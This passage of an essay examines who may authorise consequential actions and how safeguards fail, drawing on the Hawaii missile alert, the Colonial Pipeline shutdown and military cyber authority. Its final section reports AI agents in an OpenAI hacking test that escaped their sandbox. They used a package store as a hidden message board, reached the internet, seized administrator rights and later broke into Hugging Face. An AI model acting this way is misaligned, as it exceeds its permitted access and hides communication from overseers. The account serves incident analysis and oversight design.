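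Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800. An engineer who means to remove 30 types 300 by mistake. If the tool has no limits, this leaves 700 servers and the subsystem fails at once. A tool that stops at 800 prevents this, whatever number he types. If it also removes only ten servers a minute, he has twenty minutes to notice his mistake before it reaches 800. The drawback is that the removal he intended would take three minutes instead of happening immediately.

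These limits prevent false actions caused by a slip of the hand. They would also stop an engineer who correctly copied a number from a faulty procedure, because the floor depends only on how many servers remain. The floor doesn't delay ordinary work, but it becomes a serious obstacle when someone has a good reason to shut everything down, as the controllers of a fuel pipeline may in an emergency. An employer who installs a floor therefore needs to decide who can override it and how quickly.

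A missile warning must go out to the whole state at once, because it is useless to anyone it reaches after the impact, but the area it covers can still be limited. FEMA's permissions define which types of alert each authority may send and to which area, so the officer in Honolulu could not have alarmed California. Amazon has similar boundaries between its regions. After the outage, it brought forward plans to divide the index into smaller parts, called cells, so that a failure would affect fewer objects and engineers could restart each part faster. These boundaries do not delay operators, although an operator who wants to act everywhere may have to repeat the command.

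### Separate modes for testing and real use

Hawaii's officers used the same screen and login for tests and live alerts, and saw the same confirmation prompt for both. The prompt did not repeat the text of the message. Wiley found that other agencies commonly used a separate login or application for tests, and marked the test screen with colours or a watermark.

Keeping tests separate from live operations protects people who think they are testing. DHS OIG reported that the city of Monterey Park, California, once sent a live message when it meant to send a test, and its software had no way to cancel it. FEMA had recommended in 2015 that software companies let users preview and cancel alerts, but did not require it, and some companies had not complied.

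If the officials' first explanation had been right, separate modes would probably have prevented the Hawaii alert as well. But according to the corrected explanation, the officer wanted to send a live alert and had the login to do it, so separate modes would not have stopped him. Even a much better prompt would have helped little, because he was sure the alert should go out.

The delay is short in normal use, perhaps a few seconds to log in to the other system. It could be longer if a real attack came during a drill, because officers would have to realize that the situation had changed before switching over. Separate modes also make drills less realistic, since an officer who sees a test screen knows that no missile is coming. The midnight supervisor had wanted surprise and pressure, much as Kennedy wanted for future squad leaders. But a Marine practising on a sketch map can't hurt anyone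 with a bad decision, whereas Hawaii's officers practised on the terminal that controlled the real alarm. According to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), the FCC concluded that the state's frequent drills, combined with poor safeguards, had made a false alert more likely.

### A reversal prepared in advance

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) reported that within days it had added a cancellation command that staff could trigger within seconds. This command would have saved about four minutes of the cancellation process, but most of the confusion would have remained. The more useful change was a prewritten correction on the menu, which would have let an officer tell the state soon after 8:09 that there was no missile.

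A prepared reversal shortens the harm from a false action without delaying the original command, though it does not prevent the false action. It is especially valuable when people must act quickly on poor information. Its main danger is a missed action, because wrongly cancelling a true warning could send people out of their shelters just before the missile lands. A correction therefore needs its own check. On 13 January that check was easy, because Pacific Command already knew there had been no launch.

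Staff also have to practise reversing a mistaken command. Amazon's engineers knew in principle how to restart the index, but they had not done so at close to its current size. They learned how long it took during the outage, while thousands of customers waited.

### A second person at the terminal

A two-person rule requires a second person to confirm an action before it takes effect. Hawaii had no such rule for missile alerts before January 2018. Afterwards it required two officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. McGinnis argued that requiring a second officer's confirmation would have prevented the false alert, because only the man at the terminal believed the attack was real. The other officers in the room said they had heard the word "exercise".

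She was probably right about that morning. The rule works when two people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each officer mistakes a drill for an attack once in every hundred drills. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one drill in ten thousand. More generally, the chance that both are wrong is the chance that the first is wrong multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. That second probability can be small, because an officer who misses a word on a speakerphone may be sitting next to someone who caught it.

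It would have been much larger if the midnight supervisor had made a slightly different mistake. He had already departed from the script by including "This is not a drill." If he had also left out "exercise", all three officers would have heard what sounded like Pacific Command reporting an attack, and the second and third would have agreed with the first. The second number in the multiplication would then have been close to one, and the chance of a false alert would have stayed near one in a hundred however many officers signed.

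The public faced the same problem. The phone and radio warnings both came from one officer's click, so a resident who read one and then heard the other might have mistaken them for two independent sources.

At Amazon, too, a colleague who compared the typed command with the written procedure could have caught the wrong input. But if the procedure itself had contained the wrong number, the colleague would have confirmed that the command matched it. This check would have protected S3 less well than the floor, because the floor takes account of the servers themselves.

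Even a second person with separate information may confirm an alert without really checking it. An officer whose colleague is shouting that a missile is minutes away will find it hard to refuse. Hawaii also requires two people for every routine test, and after a few hundred tests the second officer may confirm out of habit. McGinnis recommended the rule only for alerts that affect a large share of the population, which would make second confirmations rare enough for officers to pay attention to them.

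The rule also makes it more likely that a justified alert won't be sent, since either person can block it. If each officer would recognize a real attack 95 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will recognize it only about 90 times. The second officer adds a delay of a few seconds if he is at the next desk, but the delay has no obvious limit if he is away from his desk or, like the day supervisor, thinks the drill is for somebody else.

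The check works better if the second person has his own source of information. While one officer prepares the alert, another could call Pacific Command back on a known number and ask whether it has reported a launch. Corporal Hernandez did something similar when he called the neighbouring unit, whose people knew things his squad could not see. The call might take up one of the 12 or so minutes that residents would have, but that is a reasonable delay to avoid frightening a whole state. In a real attack, however, the line might be busy or dead, and on 13 January the agency got no answer from FEMA at the first attempt. The officers therefore need to know beforehand how long to wait for an answer, and whether to send the warning if none comes.

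## Colonial Pipeline: a control room stops the fuel

On 7 May 2021, a control-room supervisor at Colonial Pipeline shut down the pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply. Criminals had broken into the company's computers, and the supervisor stopped the pipeline to protect it from them. The supervisor had the authority to do this without waiting for approval. The shutdown took fifteen minutes, but the company needed more than five days to begin returning the whole system to service.

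Colonial carries petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. It does not own the fuel. On a normal day it moves about 100 million gallons through 5,500 miles of pipe, and more than 50 million people depend on it.

### The morning of 7 May

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, gave the fullest account of that morning in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), his written statement to a House committee a month later. Just before 5:00 a.m. an employee found a ransom note on the IT network, the company's business computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had installed ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key.

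Colonial controlled the pipeline itself through a separate operational technology (OT) network. The employee told the operations supervisor at the control centre about the note, and the supervisor ordered the entire pipeline halted to keep the ransomware from spreading to the OT network, if it had not already. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that every line had stopped, which cut off about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

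The supervisor did not need special permission. According to Blount, Colonial gives employees of every rank "stop work authority", which they may use when they think its systems are in danger. Blount says in the hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), that Colonial trained its employees to respond to any threat, even a loose extension cord that someone might trip over. Stopping work because of a cord delays one job, but the supervisor stopped a system that had never been completely down before, except for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when companies feared that the new date would crash their computers.

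Fortune (2021) described the halt as Blount's own decision, and he once referred at the hearing to "my decision and the employees' decision". But he also told the senators that the control room supervisor had made the decision that morning, and he said the same in his written statement to the House. Most likely, the supervisor gave the order and Blount later chose to keep it in force. Blount did not say exactly when the order came, or whether anyone telephoned a more senior manager first. Nearly an hour passed between the discovery of the note and the start of the shutdown, so there was probably time for a call.

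Any Colonial employee could stop 100 million gallons of fuel a day, but Blount, the chief executive, kept the decision about the ransom for himself. He consulted lawyers and Mandiant, a security firm, and decided that evening to negotiate. Colonial paid $4.4 million the next day. It made sense to treat the two decisions differently because Blount could take a day to get advice about the ransom, whereas an attacker moving towards the pipeline's controls might have reached them within minutes.

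### Lost deliveries and panic buying

Colonial got some local lines running by hand within hours, but it did not begin restarting the whole system until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. For about five and a half days, the East Coast was without most of a pipeline that normally carried 45% of its fuel. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out. Other senators spoke of sharply higher prices. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues at the pumps. The authorities relaxed their rules to let tanker drivers work longer hours and trucks carry more fuel.

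Stations ran out of fuel both because they lost deliveries and because people bought far more than usual. The number of empty stations does not show how much each contributed, but an example gives an idea. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars that each use 1.5 gallons a day, so its stations normally sell 15,000 gallons a day. If the town gets 45% of its fuel from the pipeline, a shutdown cuts its supply by 6,750 gallons a day, or about 37,000 gallons over five and a half days.

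If each car has a 15-gallon tank, half full on average, and every driver hears the news and fills up over the weekend, they would buy an extra 75,000 gallons. That is twice what the town loses from the shutdown and as much as its stations normally sell in five days. Many stations would run dry even if the pipeline were working. The drivers would buy less the following week, but that would not help a nurse who needs petrol on Monday.

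A real town far from any port probably got more than 45% of its fuel from Colonial, so lost deliveries would have mattered more there. They would also have mattered more everywhere if the outage had lasted longer. But panic buying can empty filling stations much faster than missing deliveries can, and it probably explains much of what happened in the first few days.

The supervisor had no control over what drivers did, but the shutdown still caused the panic. Senator Rob Portman said people panic-bought fuel because they did not know how long the shortage would last. Colonial could not have told them on the first day, because its staff needed days to find out how badly the attack had damaged the company's systems. Hawaii's officials, by contrast, had good news and were slow to pass it on.

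The Colonial shutdown can much more plausibly be called a strategic effect than Amazon's outage can. It disrupted fuel supplies across much of the country, and the government changed its policy within the month. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary compliance. In late May it ordered pipeline companies to report cyber attacks, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their defences against its recommendations. The attack prompted these rules, but it would probably have drawn much less attention in Washington if it had only locked some office computers.

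### What the supervisor knew

One argument for the shutdown is that nobody at Colonial knew at 5:00 a.m. how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. The company could not rule out a physical attack on the pipeline. Someone who controlled its pumps and valves might have been able to raise the pressure until a pipe burst, and a large petrol leak can cause a deadly fire. The supervisor also had reason to act while the controls still worked. If the attackers had disabled them first, Colonial might have had to send crews to shut the pipeline down by hand.

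The main argument against the shutdown is that the employee found the note on the business network. Blount acknowledged that DarkSide does not usually attack operational systems. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant had found no evidence that the group had entered Colonial's OT network, though the investigation was continuing. The supervisor might have cut the connections between the two networks and kept the fuel moving. Portman said that Colonial did disconnect its operational systems. That would help keep an attacker out, but it would not remove harmful software that an attacker had already left inside.

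Blount told the senators that it was worth shutting the pipeline down even if there was only a "one percent chance" that the attackers had compromised the control systems. Whether this is right depends on how much harm the shutdown itself does. Shutting down is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that attackers have reached the controls, *D* is the damage a shutdown would prevent if they have, and *C* is the harm from the shutdown.

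If *p* is 1%, the damage has to be more than 100 times as bad as the shutdown to justify it. If the shutdown means five and a half days without Colonial, the attackers would have to do as much harm as about a year and a half without it. A burst pipe could kill people and close a line for a long time, but it is hard to believe the likely damage was that great.

At 5:55, however, the supervisor only had to decide whether to stop the fuel until someone could find out more, not whether to stop it for five days. If Colonial had cleared its control systems by noon, the shutdown would have interrupted deliveries for about six hours, and stored fuel could have covered most of the gap. With a 1% chance of an intrusion into the controls, a six-hour shutdown was justified if the intrusion would have caused as much damage as 25 days without the pipeline, as a serious rupture might well have. The chance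 also probably seemed much higher than 1% to someone who had just learned that criminals were inside the company's network. Blount's argument is therefore a good defence of the supervisor's order but a poor reason for keeping the pipeline closed until Wednesday.

Colonial's executives were responsible for keeping the pipeline closed, and they had far more time and advice than the supervisor. They may also have had little choice. Blount said the company had to repair critical IT systems before it could restart the pipeline. If Colonial could not run the pipeline without those systems, the ransomware might have stopped the fuel later that day whatever the supervisor did.

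The supervisor shut down the pipeline to protect its control systems, but as far as anyone knew a month later, no one had broken into them. In that respect the shutdown was a false action. It was still the right decision given what the supervisor knew, and punishing it would teach the next supervisor to wait for proof. Blount publicly called it "absolutely the right decision" and said he stood by his employees. He was also defending his own company, but Karl Eikenberry had wanted senior commanders to answer for their subordinates' actions in this way.

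Blount's defence was that the employees had done what they were trained to do, but that leaves open whether Colonial had trained them to do the right thing. Senator Maggie Hassan asked him whether any of the company's cost-benefit analyses had considered how a cyber attack might affect consumers or the American economy. He replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way." A supervisor can't be expected to predict petrol queues in several states at five in the morning, so it makes sense for that person to judge only the safety of the pipeline. But someone more senior should then have worked out in advance how a complete shutdown would affect the country, and Blount's answer suggests that nobody at Colonial had.

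### Why restarting took so long

The supervisor needed only a reasonable suspicion to stop the pipeline, and the staff could shut it down using controls that still worked. Before restarting it, Colonial had to check that the whole system was safe. Its staff had to scan their computers for malware and restore the most important ones. The company had good backups, but going through them took days. The attackers' decryption key helped, though Blount said it was not perfect. Some finance systems were only coming back into use in the week of the Senate hearing, a month after the attack.

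Colonial also had to check the pipe. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along it, enough to cover the whole system five times, while others inspected it from the air. Pipeline readings were not visible on staff screens, so employees collected them in person and reported them as they went. The company kept the fuel in the pipes under pressure, which allowed a faster restart but meant people had to watch the gauges around the clock.

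Hawley asked whether Colonial could have run the pipeline by hand in the meantime. Blount said the operations team had considered running the whole system manually, but had concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker. He added that many of the people who knew how to run it manually had retired or were about to. Colonial had almost never stopped the whole system, so its staff had little experience of restarting it. Amazon's engineers had the same difficulty when they restarted an index that had been running for years.

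The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator, inspected Colonial's control-room procedures and records between January and November 2020. In May 2022 it alleged several probable violations of its safety rules, including a failure to plan and prepare adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and proposed civil penalties of $986,400. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that the regulator had told Colonial about the alleged problems shortly after the inspections ended, several months before the attack.

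If PHMSA was right, poor preparation made the supervisor's choice harder by increasing the risks of both shutting the pipeline down and leaving it running. An unnecessary shutdown does more harm when the company is not ready to restart by hand. If it is also not ready to stop the pipeline by hand, leaving it running is riskier, because the company may lose the electronic controls before it has used them to shut down. Only the supervisor's superiors could have done the planning that would have reduced both risks.

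PHMSA also argued that Colonial's lack of a communication plan for manual operation worsened the fuel shortage and its effects on the public. *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, disputes this use of the safety rules. It says PHMSA had not made clear whether it would be safe to force a company into manual operation when the company would rather examine the situation first, and suggests that PHMSA may have been using its safety powers for political ends.

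The objection has some force. A safety regulator should not push a company to pump petrol through a system its staff cannot properly monitor, however long the queues are. Blount's account also suggests that manual operation would not have brought the whole pipeline back sooner. But having a tested plan would not have obliged the company to use it, and the company could have known which lines it could run by hand, how many people it would need and how long they would take to get there. It might have restored more local deliveries in the first two days, when drivers were deciding whether to fill their tanks. PHMSA's allegation that better planning would have reduced the shortage is plausible, but it is hard to say by how much.

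### Reversing an order and reversing its effects

Withdrawing the order to stop the pipeline would not have put people back where they would have been if it had never been given, even if the pipeline had restarted at once. Such an order looks reversible because a supervisor can withdraw it, nothing has exploded, and the fuel is still in the pipe.

Colonial failed to deliver up to 550 million gallons of fuel during the five-and-a-half-day shutdown. If it could pump 5% more than usual after the restart, it would need 110 days to make up the shortfall. In practice, ships and trucks can deliver some of the missing fuel, and people who have just filled their tanks buy less for a while. But a station that has run out still has to wait for its next delivery after the pipeline reopens, and a worker who missed a shift because there was no petrol does not get the wages back.

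The ransom is a smaller example. Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them, or 85%. But the price of bitcoin had fallen in the meantime, so the recovered coins were worth roughly $2.3 million (CBS News, 2021), a little over half of what Colonial had paid.

The effects of the shutdown also became harder to reverse the longer it lasted. In the first few hours, storage tanks and filling stations still had fuel, and few drivers knew anything was wrong. If Colonial had found its systems clean by breakfast and restarted the pipeline, hardly anyone outside the company might have noticed. By Saturday the news was out, and restarting the pipeline could no longer immediately stop people from queuing. By Wednesday thousands of stations were empty.

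An employer who classifies actions by whether staff can undo them might therefore put a pipeline shutdown in the wrong category. A more useful test is how long the action can last before people outside the company start to change what they do. Colonial probably had only hours, so its incident plan needed to get the decision about continuing the shutdown to its executives within that time. Blount's team did take over quickly, contacting the FBI within hours and joining a call with federal cybersecurity officials soon after noon. But they still could not see into their own systems, so they would have had little basis for overruling the supervisor.

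## Military cyber units: who may act, and at what level

Colonial's control-room supervisor shut down only equipment that Colonial owned. A Marine who finds hackers in his unit's computers can usually take similar steps to protect those computers. But he may not touch the computer the hackers are working from, even if the Marine Corps trusts him to call in an air strike. *The Things that Bedevil U.S. Cyber Power* (Edwards, 2025) describes Marines in the Indo-Pacific who several times detected an intruder and were ready to strike back, but received orders to hold.

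### Defending a network and entering someone else's

A military unit defending its own network can block an internet address, change passwords, remove harmful software or disconnect a computer. US doctrine calls these internal defensive measures. It uses the term response actions for what defenders do outside their network without the owner's permission. If a Marine knocks out someone else's server without permission to stop an attack on his base, that is a response action, even though his purpose is defensive.

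Ownership matters because a commander can accept a risk to his own computers, find out what they do before anyone disconnects them, and have them reconnected. Internal defence can still do harm. Disconnecting a supply system during an evacuation could strand people, but the commander can usually deal with such a mistake without involving diplomats. The US Army is now asking how much of its cyber work software could do alone. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, the Army's cyber commander said in October 2026 that humans still oversaw everything its AI agents did.

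### The case for keeping approval high

Edwards wants to delegate authority to lower levels of command, but he accepts that the usual reasons for centralizing it are real: unintended damage, exposure of intelligence sources and escalation.

The damage from a cyber attack is hard to predict because networks change constantly. Carvelli (2018), in *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities*, gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel allegedly built to wreck centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The worm spread around the world, and Carvelli, a US Army major, writes that it did irreversible damage to industrial systems along the way. That is probably an overstatement, since its designers wrote it to sabotage only equipment set up like Iran's. But even a well-resourced national team failed to keep its weapon inside the target, and a few Marines at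 a forward base would have much less time to test theirs.

An attack can also make a country lose a source of intelligence. Once the victim notices the damage, he looks for the attacker's way in and closes it, and he may find others. *Fish Out of Water* (Lospinoso, 2018) quotes Ash Carter, a former US defense secretary, complaining that intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent" US Cyber Command from using its few effective tools against the Islamic State group (ISIL). Carter would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of useful intelligence, but he said they were not. He therefore accepted the trade-off in principle but thought the agencies had judged it badly. A corporal cannot judge it because he does not know which computers his country's spies are already reading, and the government could not tell every corporal without the secret soon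 getting out.

Hackers tend to work through computers they have rented or broken into in other countries. In 2016, when Cyber Command attacked ISIL's online propaganda, officials in Washington argued over whether to warn the allies whose countries hosted the servers. An ally that later learns that American troops deleted data on its territory may become less willing to share intelligence or help with the next investigation.

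Escalation is a danger because a government that finds the American military in its network does not know who decided on the intrusion and has to guess why. Copying files and destroying them require much the same access, so it may mistake spying or a small reprisal for the start of an attack. A cyber operator may represent American policy because nobody can see how junior he is, whereas Krulak's corporal represented it because he was on camera.

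But senior approval is not always a good check. Lospinoso reports that Cyber Command originally wanted junior enlisted troops and civilians to do almost all of its most technical work, and that few commanders from lieutenant colonel upwards could do it themselves. The head of the Air Force's cyber forces told a Senate hearing, "I'm not a technologist, ma'am, I'm a fighter pilot." Such an officer may know what an ally will tolerate, but he has to take a junior's word for what the code will do. On that point he is in the same position as a second officer in Hawaii who has heard only the first officer's account of the missile.

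### From the White House to Cyber Command

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and the secret order leaked the following year. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States.

According to Carvelli, a commander under the centralized system who wanted to act outside the Pentagon's own networks asked the president or the defense secretary for approval. If either approved, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the authorization to Strategic Command, which passed the job to Cyber Command.

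This account was partly out of date by the time Carvelli's article appeared in November 2018. Cyber Command had begun reporting directly to the defense secretary that spring, and President Trump had issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the memorandum allowed the Department of Defense and Cyber Command to start operations without first getting White House approval. The memorandum's text is secret, so outsiders cannot see which operations still need the president's approval.

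The Biden administration opened a review of the memorandum, but the Pentagon evidently still has authority of this kind. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, said in September 2026 that the department received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Even a commander who no longer had to ask permission might therefore have to wait for people with the right skills.

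The 2018 memorandum moved authority out of the White House but not far down the ranks, so it would have made little difference to a corporal at a forward base. Seven years later, Edwards wrote that offensive authority lay almost entirely with Cyber Command and its subordinate Cyber National Mission Force.

In March 2026 the White House published a new cyber strategy. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* interprets it as continuing policy since 2018 and making cyber attacks a routine tool of statecraft. But making attacks routine does not settle who may approve them. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* criticises the strategy for offering plenty of "we will" and very little on the steps to follow, and notes that much of the implementation plan is classified.

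Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported in early September that the Pentagon was about to publish its own cyber strategy. The strategy was likely to emphasize giving cyber options to combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American forces in a region or for a function. That could let commanders request more kinds of attack without giving them any more authority to order one. The Navy is looking for offensive cyber tools that it can use from ships, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Seeks Edge Offensive Cyber Capabilities from Industry*. Crews could then reach targets that are not connected to the internet and avoid some of the delay of asking a distant team for help, but they would still coordinate closely with Cyber Command.

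In August 2026 the president also ordered a programme under which private companies will help attack foreign criminal groups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) invites companies to propose operations, which they would conduct under the government's direction and control. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* stresses that companies need express government approval and may not "hack back" on their own.

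### What forward units want

According to Edwards, a Marine team that catches an intruder has to report through several headquarters to Cyber Command, and the intruder has often gone by the time the team finishes. Cyber Command preferred to wait for its more experienced operators, although many of the Marines had worked on national missions at its headquarters.

Edwards served with such a unit, so he knows the procedure well, but he gives no dates, targets or number of cases. It is also unclear what the Marines would have achieved, because an intruder who loses one rented server can rent another.

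Whether the Marines need their own authority depends largely on how long the target stays available. Suppose half the servers that intruders use disappear every six hours. If approval takes twelve hours, only a quarter will still be there. If it takes one hour, 89% will be, so Cyber Command could solve most of the problem by keeping an officer on duty who answers quickly. But if half the servers disappear every ten minutes, fewer than 2% will survive a one-hour wait, and only someone who can act without asking will catch many of them. Edwards mentions adversaries who strike "in seconds" and decisions that take "hours or days", but the server used for such a strike may stay up for weeks.

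He proposes delegated authorities modelled on fire support coordination measures, the lines and areas that commanders draw on a map to show artillery crews and pilots where they may fire freely, where they must ask first and where they may not fire. The system works because a shell lands in one place and its blast has a roughly known radius. Commanders could draw up a similar list of network addresses, but an address can pass to a new customer overnight, and one machine may hold a criminal's files alongside a clinic's. If the list of forbidden machines included those that American spies were using, it would reveal the spies' locations to everyone who read it. A central office could avoid this by answering yes or no about one address at a time, without giving reasons.

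Edwards also asks why commanders who can order artillery and air strikes cannot order a cyber attack that merely disrupts something. The comparison overlooks that commanders can usually order such strikes only where their government has already decided to fight, or in self-defence. If a hacker rents a computer in Europe, an artillery officer in Japan may not shell the building that houses it. Even in the war in Afghanistan, McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses.

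The argument for delegation is much stronger in a war. Carvelli imagines a commander who can stop the enemy's communications by bombing a building or releasing a virus on a router. He can approve the bomb himself within minutes, but permission for the virus takes hours or days, so he tends to plan on the bomb. A rule meant to prevent unpredictable damage may lead him to choose damage that is certain and permanent. Carvelli adapted this scenario from an earlier article and does not name a real case. But Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command, said in 2017 that using cyber was in some cases harder than using conventional weapons.

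### Limits based on effect

Carvelli proposes letting operational commanders, the senior officers who run campaigns, use cyber attacks whose effects they can reverse. National leaders would approve a list of methods in advance. He suggests four methods, but each leaves something the attacker cannot undo.

| Attack | How the attacker reverses it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a website with traffic from many hijacked computers | Stops the traffic | Business or warnings lost while the site was down, and complaints from the computers' owners |
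| Encrypting important programs | Decrypts them | Days of checking and repair |
| Scrambling a system's data and software | Puts them back in order | The same, plus errors if staff changed anything in the meantime |
| Faking damage that has not happened | Reveals the deception | Whatever people did because they believed it |

Carvelli suggests that the United States could encrypt systems at North Korea's two oil refineries and decrypt them when it wanted fuel to flow again. DarkSide did something similar to Colonial, which could not restart quickly even with a decryption key. Carvelli calls all his examples temporary and nondestructive, yet he acknowledges that this attack would affect food production as well as military vehicles. Restoring the refineries would not undo any hunger the attack had caused.

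He also argues that reversible effects make escalation less likely, because even if an attack reached a country's nuclear command system, the adversary could restore it. But a government that suddenly cannot communicate with its nuclear forces does not know that the attacker intends the effect to be temporary, and it may act before it finds out. Reversing the damage also will not restore lost access for intelligence work, because the victim will still know how the attacker got in.

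Stuxnet shows another limit of Carvelli's rule. He thinks a reversible version could have damaged the centrifuges as intended while giving other victims a way to stop it. But destroying a centrifuge is irreversible, so under the rule a commander could not have used the weapon for its main purpose.

Limits based on effect are still a sensible way to delegate, provided they restrict more than the method of attack. A commander might be allowed to flood one propaganda site hosted inside the war zone with traffic for an hour, after an intelligence officer has cleared the address. Cyber Command allegedly carried out this type of attack on North Korea in 2017 and then stopped it, and Carvelli says nobody reported unintended consequences. One secret operation is weak evidence, but flooding a website is easier to stop than most attacks.

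The August 2026 memorandum on private companies also sorts operations by effect, into surveillance operations and effects operations, and companies need approval for both. According to Mondaq, surveillance operations can include temporary disruption that is not meant to cause physical effects or make systems less usable, while effects operations can go as far as destruction.

### A server in an allied country

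Suppose a corporal on night watch at an American base in Japan notices at 2:10 a.m. that a supply computer has just begun sending a 36-gigabyte folder of files to an unfamiliar address. At 10 megabytes a second, the intruder will have all of it in an hour. The address belongs to a hosting company in the Netherlands, a US ally. The corporal has found the password for the company's server in the intruder's software and could log in and wipe the server within minutes.

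The detailed orders of real units are mostly secret. A division of authority consistent with what is public might look like this:

| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Save records of the intrusion and alert Cyber Command | The corporal, at once | Others need the evidence, and it may disappear |
| Block traffic to the server | The corporal, at once | It affects only his own network, and he can undo it in seconds |
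| Disconnect the supply computer | The corporal, unless it is on a list of essential machines | The harm is small if staff can work without it |
| Disconnect the whole supply system | The base commander | Troops elsewhere may depend on it |
| Let the intruder continue, to learn more about him | A senior network defender, with intelligence staff | More files will leave in the meantime |
| Ask the Dutch authorities to seize the server | Cyber Command, with diplomats and law enforcement | The request reveals what the Americans know, and Dutch law applies |
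| Log in to the server just to look | Cyber Command or higher | It is still entry into a foreign computer, and spies may be watching the same machine |
| Flood, encrypt or wipe the server | The defense secretary, or an officer with explicit authority from him | It may hurt other customers, and the Dutch may treat it as an act by the United States |

If the corporal blocks the address at 2:12, the intruder has 1.2 gigabytes, about 3% of the folder. The block protects the rest without affecting any system in the Netherlands. Wiping the server there could at best deprive the intruder of that 3%, and only if he had not already copied it elsewhere.

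The better argument for going further is that the intruder may be using the same server against other bases. If so, wiping it would destroy evidence of who the other victims are. The server may also belong to someone the intruder hacked, such as a Dutch dentist who uses it for appointments. The Dutch police could seize it with its contents intact, but they might take days, and the intruder might notice the block and leave before they arrived.

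If blocking failed and the intruder was about to disable the base's air defences, the corporal would need a much faster answer. Cyber Command should decide in advance who takes his call at two in the morning and what that person may approve. If the server were in a country at war with the United States, Dutch objections would not matter, but the corporal still would not know whether American spies were using it.

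## OpenAI, June 2026: on-call staff let a test run continue

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious activity on an internal network. The on-call staff found that it came from AI systems OpenAI was testing, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, AI systems in another round of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

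OpenAI described these events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. The report does not state the rank of the on-call staff, who may have been experienced engineers. But they were in much the same position as Krulak's corporal, because on-call staff are the first to receive an alert and must decide what to do or whom to tell.

### A hacking test with some safeguards off

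The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can break into software. OpenAI ran it with some of the usual safeguards off to find out the most a model could do. Each model operated as an agent, meaning it could run commands and use tools by itself, in some cases for days. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store running Artifactory. Many training and test runs shared one login to it. An agent that could not solve its task had little to try except the package store, and many agents were stuck. In OpenAI's trials, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were never solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible.

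### What a team saw in late May

The problem began in training, several weeks before the alert. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, using the store as an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

OpenAI reports that at about that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The report does not identify the team or explain what it did next. Nobody closed the board. Agents were still sending requests to outside addresses through the store on 4 June and exchanging messages there on 17 June.

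This may have been a better chance to prevent the attack than the alert of 27 June. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to his timeline, OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model, which later did most of the hacking, on 11 June, sixteen days after agents first got online through the store. The new model could also use the store and benefit from the notes earlier models had left there.

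OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. If somebody had closed the board by 11 June, the model would have had less practice at using it. It would probably still have learned some bad habits, because agents had improvised other ways to communicate during training.

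### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store and created accounts for themselves. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which succeed. The responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network.

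The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff "decided" the test did not need to stop, but OpenAI's word is "advised". If OpenAI's word is accurate, somebody else may have made the decision, but OpenAI does not name anyone or give the staff's reasons.

One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and hackers ordinarily do port sweeps. Someone who traces a hacking alarm to a hacking test can easily think the test explains it. OpenAI's responders may have made the opposite mistake from the warning officer in Hawaii, who took an exercise for a real attack. The activity was also inside OpenAI's research environment, and as far as the responders knew, it had harmed nobody else.

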